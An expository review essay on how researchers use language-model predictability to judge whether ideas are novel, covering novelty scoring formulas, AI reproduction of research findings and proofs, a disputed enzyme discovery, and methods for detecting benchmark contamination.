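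They score each combination of atoms in two ways. For coherence, they trained a small model to predict the atoms in a paper from one another, much as a language model predicts words. The coherence of a set *S* of atoms $a_1,\dots,a_n$ is its average log probability:

$$C(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(a_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

This is the average surprisal with the sign reversed. Zhang and Evans treated high perplexity as a sign of a surprising paper, whereas here low perplexity counts in an idea's favour, because improbable combinations of atoms are mostly nonsense. The two uses are compatible because Zhang and Evans's model predicts the words of an abstract, while this one predicts which methods belong together.

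Novelty enters through the second score, which is based on people. Artiles and colleagues split each author's atoms into two parts and trained a pair of networks to recognise which parts came from the same author. The networks can then estimate how well any combination suits any of 39,791 authors. Availability, *A(S)*, is the median match among the best-suited authors. The median stops one prolific generalist from making an idea look available to a whole community. Unavailability is *U(S)* = −*A(S)*, and the final score is

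$$F_\beta(S)=(1-\beta)\,z_C(S)+\beta\,z_U(S),$$

where $z_C$ and $z_U$ are the two scores in standard deviations from the average candidate. With β set to 0.7, Artiles and colleagues ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and kept the top 300. A language model then turned each set into a short proposal.

A weighted sum of coherence and unavailability can still give noise a high score. A combination one standard deviation above average in coherence and 1.5 above in unavailability scores 1.35, while a combination one standard deviation below average in coherence and 2.5 above in unavailability scores 1.45. A minimum level of coherence would exclude the second combination.

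To test the scores, Artiles and colleagues built everything from data before 2025 and checked which combinations appeared in papers during 2025. They selected less than 1% of the candidates and recovered the 2025 combinations at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. A random 1% of candidates would contain about 1% of the combinations that later appeared, so their selection contained at most 36% of them. For strictly novel combinations, giving weight to unavailability raised the rate to 3.24 times chance, which would be about 3% of them at the same selection size.

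The gap between the two figures suggests that the scores are much better at identifying the kind of work a field already does than at predicting new directions. The test is also somewhat at odds with the aim, because it can confirm an idea only if somebody published it within a year, and the idea was evidently available to that author. The most "alien" suggestions would count as failures even if they were good.

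Both scores depend on which papers are in the collection. A technique that every statistician knows may look unavailable if few authors in the collection have used it. Since every proposal recombines the same 273 atoms, the method cannot produce a concept that the field does not yet have.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Padmakumar and colleagues, in *Measuring LLM Novelty as the Frontier of Original and High-Quality Output* (2025), build quality into the definition of novelty. For a text written by a model, they measure originality *o* as the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the model's training data, and give the text a quality score *q* between 0 and 1. Its novelty is the harmonic mean of the two:

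$$\text{novelty}=\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of only 0.18. Random letters have a quality of zero, so their harmonic mean is zero however original they are, whereas their weighted sum could still be high.

The formula relies on *q* to separate new ideas from noise, so a person or model must judge the quality of each text. Any error in that judgement carries over into the novelty score, which is a bigger problem for untested research proposals than for poems or short stories. Originality here also means new wording, so a fluent paraphrase of a familiar idea can score well on both originality and quality. Because the formula combines the two into one number, a low score doesn't show whether the text is unoriginal or bad.

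### What mathematicians single out

The measures described so far rest on their designers' views of what makes work interesting. In *What makes a theorem interesting?* (November 2026), Gangloff instead inferred this from mathematicians' choices. The data come from Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. Contributors had marked 3,205 of its 237,115 hand-written theorems as main results. Others appear on curated lists such as the "100 theorems", or have names, like Fermat's little theorem.

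Gangloff computed 15 features of each theorem and its proof, then fitted weights to predict which theorems people had singled out. One feature is the average surprisal of the theorem's statement under the base model Qwen3-8B, with the theorem's name hidden. The table gives the AUROC for several predictors when theorems are compared only within the same subfield.

| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
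|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the statement | 0.491 | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results beneath it | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| All features plus a language model's rating | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the full set. Surprisal performed far below chance on lists and names, so the theorems people singled out were usually the less surprising ones. Ranking theorems from least to most surprising would give about 0.70 on both, almost as good as the best single feature. For main results, surprisal didn't help in either direction.

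When Gangloff combined surprisal with the other features, its weight was also negative, both in the weights shared by the three groups and in those for named theorems (−0.44). If everything else is equal, a theorem whose surprisal is one standard deviation higher has 0.64 times the odds of having a name.

Famous theorems may be predictable partly because they are famous. Textbooks repeat them, so a model trained on those books will predict their statements more easily, even with the names removed. Gangloff found that the features predicted authors' choices no worse in papers posted after the models' release, which suggests that memory is not needed. But that test used ordinary research papers, where features of the statement barely beat chance (0.529), so it is weak evidence about why famous theorems are predictable.

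Another feature measures novelty more directly, as the distance in meaning between a theorem and the closest earlier result in the library. Its shared weight was positive, so a theorem scored slightly higher if it was unlike earlier results, whereas improbable wording lowered its score. The feature was weak on its own, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.55.

Gangloff also tested whether the features could pick out a real theorem from duller variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, written by a language model. They ranked the real theorem first in 62% of groups, against 26% for a random choice. Nearly all of this success came from the surprisal of the statement given the text before it in the file. Authors write that text to lead up to the theorem they have chosen, so it reveals which statement is real. Without that text, the features ranked the real theorem first in only 33% of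 groups, against 21% for a random choice, and this smaller advantage did not carry over to types of variant absent from the training data.

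## If a model can reproduce an idea, was the idea already known?

Researchers draw opposite conclusions when a model reproduces an idea. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents research questions from published machine learning papers, without the papers' methods or conclusions, and counted each finding an agent recovered as a sign of the agent's ability. Under Gahner Larsen's rule, an idea that a model can produce is not novel, so the same success would count against the original paper.

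It is hard to treat a model's recovery of a finding as evidence both that the model can do research and that the finding was already known. If the model was just repeating something known, its success is no evidence that it can do research.

### Why a model might succeed

| Explanation | What success implies about the paper | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model remembers the paper | Nothing, since the model got the idea from it | Success drops on papers newer than the model, or answers repeat the paper's wording |
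| The prompt gives the idea away | Nothing | Success drops when the tester removes the hint |
| The idea is an easy inference | It may be new, but a competent reader could have had it | Weak models succeed, most attempts work, and specialists need only hours |
| The idea is a hard inference that the model can make | It may be new and difficult | Only the strongest models succeed, and specialists had tried and failed |

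None of these explanations implies that anyone knew the idea before the paper appeared. A filter that labels the paper old is correct only if someone had already published the idea, for instance in a work that the model learned from and the authors missed. Confirming this requires finding the earlier work.

The explanations also have no sharp boundaries between them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum proposed by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model repeats a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it combines known techniques in ways that can amount to real research. They add that it can be hard to judge where a given solution lies.

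### Guessing a paper from its references

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could work out a paper's idea from the works it cites. It used 643 papers, including talks from the machine learning conference ICML 2026 and articles from five Nature journals. For each paper, a model saw the titles and abstracts of cited works that had appeared earlier and proposed five hypotheses. Other models then judged whether each hypothesis described the same core idea as the paper's title and abstract.

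Chen and colleagues also built a pipeline from the four best models. Each model proposed five hypotheses and could revise them after the other models reviewed them. A tournament then reduced the 20 hypotheses to five.

| | Best single model | Four-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that matched, all papers | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| Hypotheses that matched, papers first public after 22 March 2026 | 12.4% | 31.1% |
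| Papers with at least one matching hypothesis | 55.1% | 57.1% |

(The 12.4% comes from a smaller panel of judges, which gave the best single model 14.5% on the full set. The 55.1% uses the best single model in each field.)

The first two rows are shares of hypotheses, not of papers. The model generated five hypotheses for each paper, so a rate of 13.3% doesn't mean that it missed 87% of the papers. A filter that rejected a paper whenever at least one of the five matched would have rejected more than half of this collection, even though a leading journal or conference had already selected every paper in it.

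The pipeline nearly tripled the share of hypotheses that matched but hardly changed the share of papers with at least one match. It mostly found more matches for papers that a single model could already match. On papers with at least one match, roughly 60% of the pipeline's hypotheses matched, compared with about a quarter of a single model's. The comparison slightly disadvantages the pipeline, because judges skipped hypotheses they had written themselves and so checked fewer than four per paper on average. But the pipeline's hypotheses were also longer, averaging 114 words against 56, which may have made them easier to match.

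To keep the paper itself out of the prompt, Chen and colleagues listed each cited work under a code, without naming the journal or conference that published it, and excluded anything published on or after the paper's own date. But the reference list is still a hint, because authors choose references to suit an idea they already have. A paper that applies a method from statistical physics to protein folding will cite work on both, and anyone who sees the two together can guess much of the idea. Chen and colleagues designed the pipeline to use this hint, telling the tournament's judges to prefer whichever hypothesis better fitted the "latent research idea implied by that bibliography". A match therefore shows that a model can predict an idea from its reference list, which is much easier than predicting it from everything the field had published.

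Memory probably explains only part of the success. Match rates were lower on papers first public after 22 March 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff that Chen and colleagues assigned to any of the models. The average drop was 2.7 percentage points for single models, and the drop for the pipeline was 8.5. Those papers also came from a different mix of fields, so the drop does not measure memory directly. The cutoff is also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues estimated it by subtracting 116 days from the 16 July release date of one model, Kimi K3. They collected the journal articles on 14 July, so if the release date is used as a stricter cutoff, none of those articles is certain to be new to Kimi K3.

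*How much do language models memorize?*, one of their examples, measures a model's capacity by training it on data with no pattern to learn, so that anything it predicts must come from memory. Kimi K3 proposed the same method, and the judges unanimously called it a match. However, the paper had been online since 2025, so Kimi K3 may have trained on it. The hypothesis also lacks the paper's main result, that such models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Even if Kimi K3 had never seen the paper, the match would show only that the experiment was predictable, not its result.

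Chen and colleagues have not yet checked the judges' decisions against human judgments. The judges also disagreed with each other, and those from Anthropic and OpenAI accepted more of the pipeline's hypotheses than the two Chinese models did. A stricter definition of a match would lower every figure in the table.

### Hypotheses that later appeared in papers

A tester can also have a model generate ideas first, then check whether later papers contain them. *ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that searches AI papers for gaps, such as a method nobody has tested on a standard dataset, and has a language model write hypotheses to fill them. The model, GLM-4.7, came out on 22 December 2025, and Choi gave it only literature from before 2026. OpenAI's o3 then compared each hypothesis with up to five papers published from January 2026 onwards.

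Of 103 hypotheses, 40 (39%) matched a later paper. The rate varied by topic, from 2 of 12 in efficient inference to 8 of 12 in work on models that handle images as well as text. In alignment it was 3 of 10. As a check on o3, Choi also compared the hypotheses with papers on unrelated topics, and o3 marked only one of the 103 as a match.

Some of the 40 papers may have been online before their official publication date. Counting only matches with preprints, whose first public date is known, leaves 27 hypotheses, or 26%. In those cases the model cannot have learned the idea from the matching paper, because the paper came out after the model. A predictability filter that used GLM-4.7 could still have rated the paper as less novel because of the match.

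The filter would have been right to reject a paper only if its idea was already in the literature before 2026. A panel of AI judges had labelled each hypothesis as new or as already covered by existing work. Of the 21 they considered covered, 12 (57%) appeared in later papers, compared with 24 of the 71 (34%) they considered new. If the labels are correct, rejecting the matching papers would have been right in 12 cases and wrong in 24.

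The difference between 57% and 34% could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Choi suggests, but has not tested, that hypotheses in busy areas are more likely both to have precedents and to match a later paper. If so, a model could score well at predicting future papers by proposing whatever a busy field is about to do.

Matching any later paper is also easier than matching one chosen in advance, as Reconstruction requires. The match rate also depends on the time allowed, as Choi's second run shows. With the starting date moved back to June 2024, 44 of 87 hypotheses (51%) matched a later paper. The model may have trained on some of those papers, but it also had 27 months of publications to match, so the higher rate does not measure memory.

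### Finding the answer by experiment

Agents in FIRE-Bench could run experiments, so they did not have to guess the findings. In one task, they had to determine how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long prompt. Published work found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. An agent that had never encountered this result could move the information around and measure how accuracy changed.

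Repeating an experiment and getting the same result provides very little evidence about whether the finding was already known. It shows that the finding can be replicated, which scientists normally regard as a strength. A filter that penalised papers for this would favour results that nobody can replicate.

The research question can also reveal much of the experimental design. Anyone asked about the effect of position knows to vary position, and the best agent scored 91.7 out of 100 on that task. The score, F1, combines the share of an agent's claims that were correct with the share of the paper's findings that it recovered. Agents did much worse when they had to invent a control. In a study of racial bias in medical predictions, the human researchers first removed every indication of race from patients' notes and then added back a single label. All the agents skipped the first step, and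 two scored zero.

The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 46.7 over the 30 main tasks. Wang and colleagues ran most of the experiments in August 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

They also looked for signs of memory by comparing tasks of similar difficulty based on papers from before and after each model's cutoff. On hard tasks, an agent using GPT-5 averaged 22.6 on the older papers and 31.0 on the newer ones, the opposite of what memory would produce. On medium tasks, it averaged 44.5 on the older papers and 23.1 on the newer ones. Each group had at most eight tasks, so the comparison can rule out only a very large effect.

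Scores often varied between repeated runs. On one task, Claude Code's three runs averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, consistent with two perfect scores and one zero. A tester who ran the agent only once could have concluded either that the finding was easy to reproduce or that it was impossible for the agent to reproduce.

### One attempt or a thousand

Suppose that a model produces a given idea with probability *p* each time someone asks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

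$$P(\text{at least one match})=1-(1-p)^k.$$

For an idea that the model produces once in 500 attempts, *p* is 0.002:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 86% |

The idea and the model are the same in every row, but a tester who asks the model once will almost certainly call the idea novel, while one who asks 1,000 times will probably call it known.

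The formula also shows that a few failures prove little. If *n* attempts have all failed, any *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at least 0.05 remains plausible at the 95% level. So *p* could still be as high as 95% after one failure, 26% after ten, and 0.3% after 1,000.

When ideas differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into the formula overestimates how many a model will reproduce. Suppose a model produces each idea in half of a set with probability 0.004 on each attempt and can never produce the other half. Using the average of 0.002, the formula predicts that 1,000 attempts would reproduce 86% of the ideas, but they would reproduce only 49%. Reconstruction shows a similar effect. If the pipeline's hypotheses had matched independently, a judge should have found at least one match for about 80% of the papers. The judge found one for only 57%, because the matches were concentrated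 on certain papers.

A tester can spot a match among 1,000 answers only because they already have the paper. A researcher without it would have to pick the good idea out of all 1,000, so just because a model can eventually produce an idea doesn't mean the idea was available in practice. This matters less in mathematics, where software can check proofs and pick out a correct one.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

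The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so no model can have learned the solutions from the literature. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also told contributors not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except through services that retain no data. They tested four AI systems on ten problems. Expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and found at least one acceptable solution for seven of the problems.

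The solutions help explain how the systems found them. One problem came from Richard Schwartz, who had recently settled a long-standing conjecture about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Schwartz rewrote the question so that a solver could not just cite the published theorem. Before the test, he predicted that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who did not know it might need years.

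Three systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's earlier proof. Several solutions reused his terminology and even his letter labels without citing him. The systems had evidently drawn on his paper, and Schwartz himself considered the remaining step manageable. The result was new to the literature, but a referee could reasonably call it a routine extension.

Another problem was to determine whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that the process can't. One system proved the same result by a different method, which impressed the referees. It reached the same theorem but not the same proof, so whether it reproduced the mathematicians' work depends on which counts as the idea. Mathematicians often value a new proof for techniques they can use elsewhere.

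### What a certificate of failure needs

The same ten problems show how quickly a certificate that "AI could not do this", of the kind Viola proposes, can go out of date. In late April 2026, the problems' authors tried them on several leading models with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models solved none. About five weeks later, the four systems in the main test had up to 24 hours and solved seven between them.

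This contrast is partly due to selection, because the organisers used the April trials to screen out easy problems. The two tests also used different systems, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was tested only in the second because it was not available in April under the project's data retention rules. But an author who had relied on the April result would still have been wrong about most of the problems by June.

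The choice of system matters as much as the date. In October 2026, the project tested five systems on ten new problems, with First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) allowing one attempt at each. Some system solved every problem, according to First Proof (2026), but the systems differed enormously:

| System | Problems solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which combines several models | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
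| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| A system built on Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

An author who used only Kimi K3 could have spent about $200 on each theorem and certified in good faith that all ten were beyond AI. Running GPT-6 Astra would have shown that seven of the certificates were wrong, for less than $4 each.

The prompt also affects how much a system has to discover. The prompt for Schwartz's problem included the answer, √3, and left only the proof to find, while the one about the random process was to "prove or disprove" a statement. A mathematician facing an open question usually doesn't know the answer or whether a short proof exists.

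A useful certificate would therefore name the model, the date, the exact prompt, any tools, the number of attempts and the cost. In an invented example, GPT-6 Astra was given a theorem's statement, told to prove or disprove it, and failed in 50 separate attempts on 3 October 2026, at a total cost of $180. By the formula above, this would suggest that the model's chance of success per attempt was below about 6%. It would not show whether a longer search, a better prompt or the next model would succeed.

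According to Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao has criticised companies for announcing AI successes but not failures, and for often leaving out the number of attempts and the cost. Adamczewski and Bloom responded with a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a fixed budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the four other models solved none. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) also states the number of problems attempted, reporting that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each.

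Certificates of failure would have the opposite reporting bias. Authors would publish the conversations in which AI failed to prove their theorems, but they would have little reason to mention the ones in which it succeeded. A journal could correct this only by running the tests itself or requiring authors to report every attempt.

### When nobody had the answer

Proofs of long-standing open problems show most clearly that a model can produce new ideas. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had been trying to settle since 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that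 the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The model could not have remembered a published proof, because there wasn't one. The problem's wording can't have made a proof obvious either, since specialists had known that wording for more than two decades without publishing one. The best explanation is that the model made a hard inference, though it surely drew on techniques from earlier papers, as human mathematicians do.

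The rule can misjudge people's papers as well as a model's own discoveries. Suppose a mathematician had submitted a proof of the conjecture in September 2026 to an editor with access to OpenAI's model. The model might well have produced a proof too, and under the rule the editor would then have rejected one of the most important results in the field as unoriginal, even though nobody had published it.

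The model did not solve every problem it tried, which gives some idea of the effort involved. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems given to the model, and that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. It very roughly estimates the average computing cost per result at $100 to $1,000. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This suggests that most of the successes did not need repeated attempts, but without the remaining prompts, outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

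In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same theorem, VP ≠ VNP. A Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, puts the releases about four hours apart. The theorem is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP and means that certain polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using addition and multiplication. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs shared some ideas but differed at key steps. A Czech report, miho's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes them as independently developed.

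The two companies' proofs suggest that the result had come within reach of the strongest models at about the same time. That makes it less surprising that a particular company found the proof, but it does not make the theorem any less new. If we rejected any result another model can reproduce, each company's proof would disqualify the other's, and a theorem that had resisted nearly fifty years of effort would count as old on the day it was first proved. 张 quotes the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur as saying that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had, which also counts against inferring that an idea was already known because a model can reproduce it.

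### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

Establishing where an idea came from is much harder when someone already had it but had not published it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found an enzyme system accompanied by a series of repeated DNA sequences. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of gene editing. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours, and Anthropic described its scientists' direction as only "high-level".

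Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist associated with the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new, saying his team had already found the system and had shared its unpublished research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. According to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre called the two findings "essentially the same" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

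Other biologists questioned how difficult the discovery was. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that nobody knew the system's function when the discovery was announced.

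All four explanations for a successful reproduction are therefore possible here:

| Explanation | How it would apply | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Claude learned of the system from the Copenhagen team's conversations, which Anthropic denies | An independent audit of the training data |
| A hint in the prompt | Anthropic's scientists directed the agents towards the right enzymes | The full prompts and logs |
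| An easy inference | Anyone searching the same data carefully would notice the repeats | Repeating the search with weaker models |
| A hard inference | Claude noticed something that specialists would usually miss | Giving the same data to specialists who do not know the result |

Two groups that search the same public DNA data can also find the same thing without exchanging information, so the match by itself is weak evidence of copying. The Copenhagen team's use of Claude makes copying conceivable, but it doesn't show that anything passed from those conversations to the agents.

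If Mestre's account of the timing is right, his team made the finding before Claude did. Claude's finding could still have been new to the literature, because the team had not published theirs. A reproduction test could not settle who was first, and it could be unfair to the Copenhagen researchers if they submitted their paper now. A current model might reproduce their finding after training on Anthropic's announcement, and a filter would then penalize them for their own discovery. Dated drafts and laboratory records would be much better evidence of when they made it.

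## Does a predictable test question mean the model has seen it?

People who build tests for AI models use predictability to look for old material rather than new. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and it measures ability only if the models haven't trained on the questions. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. Researchers call this membership inference. They usually assume that training on a text makes it more predictable to the model, and conclude that an unusually predictable question has leaked into the training data. This reasoning has the same weakness as Gahner Larsen's rule about ideas, because something can be predictable without being old.

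### What leaked questions do to a score

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, deliberately trained models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They mixed the questions into general training examples and varied how often each one appeared. A Mistral model with seven billion parameters gave these shares of correct answers:

| Times each leaked question appeared | Leaked questions | Paraphrases of them | Other MMLU questions |
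|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.1% | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 60.1% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 97.2% | 46.3% |

The model did only slightly better on other MMLU questions, so most of the gain came from remembering particular questions. It did almost as well on paraphrases of those questions, so it had learned more than their wording.

These questions leaked during fine-tuning, a short stage of extra training in which each example has a large effect. A leak during pretraining is diluted by far more text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed close to those of uncontaminated models up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. The gains vanished when the problems were reworded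 or had different numbers. The largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without memorising them, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few copies would help a model that can nearly solve them.

Training on even one copy of the test set made its solutions easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the lowest surprisal an uncontaminated model could reach on the test set with unlimited computing power, and almost every model trained on a single copy had lower surprisal than that. A detector could therefore find a leak that had hardly changed the model's score.

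### Scoring one question at a time

Between 2018 and 2023, researchers proposed several ways to use surprisal to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. In this table, *S(x)* is the average surprisal of text *x* under the tested model. A low *S(x)* suggests that the model was trained on *x*.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| Loss, or perplexity | $S(x)$ |
| Zlib ratio | $S(x)$ divided by the size of $x$ after compression |
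| Reference model | $S(x)-S_{\text{ref}}(x)$, where the second term comes from another model |
| Min-K% | Average surprisal of the $k$% least likely tokens in $x$ |

The tester picks a threshold and flags every text that scores below it. The loss score can mislead, because "one, two, three, four" is predictable whether or not the model trained on it. The zlib ratio partly corrects for this by dividing surprisal by the text's size after compression with zlib, a file compressor. Repetitive text compresses to a small size, which raises its score, so it needs a lower surprisal to be flagged. A reference model serves the same purpose, because text that is easy for every model to predict will have low surprisal under both the tested model and the reference model.

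Min-K% relies on the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens the model finds very unlikely. Suppose that each of ten tokens in one text has a surprisal of 2 bits, while another text has eight tokens at 0.5 bits and two at 8 bits. Both average 2 bits, so the loss score can't tell them apart. With *k* set to 20, Min-K% gives the first text 2 and the second 8, and the first looks more like training data. A later version, Min-K%++, also adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each position. Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, give its formula for a token as

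$$\frac{\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over the tokens the model might have produced there. The score averages this over the least likely tokens, and a high value suggests training.

### Testing a whole dataset

A single question gives weak evidence, so other methods combine evidence from many. An order test, which Oren and colleagues developed, uses the fact that a benchmark's questions usually have a fixed but arbitrary order in the published file. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer that order. The tester computes the likelihood of the file as published and again after each of *N* random shuffles. If *r* of the shuffled versions are at least as likely as the original, the p-value is

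$$p=\frac{1+r}{1+N}.$$

If the published order is more predictable to the model than all 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01. Easy questions don't lower *p* by themselves, because shuffling changes only the order of the questions. But the test can detect leaked questions only if the model trained on them in their published order. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (Choi, Khanov and colleagues, 2025) mixed seen and unseen Wikipedia texts in known proportions. The order test's score correlated at only 0.08 with the proportion seen, as expected given that the model had probably never trained on the seen texts in the order of the test file.

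CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, measures how the model reacts to examples. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, proposed it in October 2025. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the average log probability of the tokens in a question *x*.
2. Put one or more other questions from the same dataset in front of *x* and compute the average for *x* again.
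3. Subtract the first average from the second to get the change, Δ(*x*).
4. Repeat for all *N* questions and report the share for which the change is negative.

$$\text{CoDeC score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0]$$

The examples show the dataset's format and vocabulary to a model that hasn't trained on it, so the model's confidence usually rises. A model that has trained on the dataset gains little from the examples, and they may disrupt its recall of the exact wording. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

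CoDeC detects familiarity with a kind of text more than memory of particular items. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. They accept that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training data.

### How well the detectors work

The results depend heavily on how the seen and unseen texts differ. The first two columns of numbers below give the AUROC for telling seen datasets from unseen ones. The first column is from Zawalski and colleagues, and the second is from *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026). The third column, also from *Uncovering the Tells*, gives the share of seen datasets that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the unseen ones. The last column is for single texts and is from *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026).

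| Method | Datasets, 2025 | Datasets, 2026 | Caught at 5% false alarms | Single texts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.757 | 0.585 | 12% | 0.65 |
| Min-K% | 0.785 | 0.599 | 13% | 0.66 |
| Zlib ratio | 0.896 | 0.759 | 15% | 0.68 |
| CoDeC | 0.999 | 0.961 | 70% | Not tested |

CoDeC looks excellent in the first two columns, but the seen datasets there were mostly parts of large pretraining collections, while the unseen ones were newer benchmarks, news and other material. A method could score well just by telling these kinds of text apart.

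Shi and colleagues removed most such differences. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and matched the seen and unseen texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in quality and date. They also discarded candidate unseen texts that shared too many 13-grams with the training data. The 15 methods that needed no labelled examples averaged an AUROC of 0.58, and the zlib ratio did best with 0.68. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the texts, AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the loss score's AUROC rose by 0.29 while the zlib ratio's fell by 0.31. A high AUROC on unmatched texts may therefore be weak evidence that a method detects training.

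Purpose-built maths datasets were an exception. The better methods averaged 0.86 on these and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the zlib ratio reached 0.99 with the largest OLMo 2 model. This is encouraging for people who audit maths benchmarks. However, the methods did much worse on maths from web pages and forums, so the subject alone doesn't explain the high scores.

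More computing power doesn't seem to solve the general problem. The strongest attacks train many reference models, some with the text and some without, and check which group the tested model's score on that text fits better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to models with up to a billion parameters. The approach could detect training data, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

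The closest test to a real audit is by Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, published in June 2026. They tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models. Dataset inference combines several of the older scores and tests whether a suspect set looks more like training data than a reference set does. One form needs a reference set of real, unseen texts, and the other has a model write one. These are the totals across their tests:

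| Method | Correct results | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real reference texts | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Dataset inference with generated reference texts | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 49% |
| All | 201 of 335 | 60% |

CoDeC's total counts inconclusive scores as failures. CoDeC's main weakness was that it couldn't separate two halves of the same dataset. In one test, it flagged both the half the models had trained on and the half held back, for all four datasets and all four model sizes.

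Dataset inference with real reference texts failed when the two sets differed for a reason other than the model having seen one of them. It flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test, as seen by all three OLMo 2 models, although Zarzecki and colleagues say these models had not trained on them. The published training and test questions may differ in difficulty or style. Some flags could also be real leaks, since developers' documentation may not list every copy of a benchmark in their web data.

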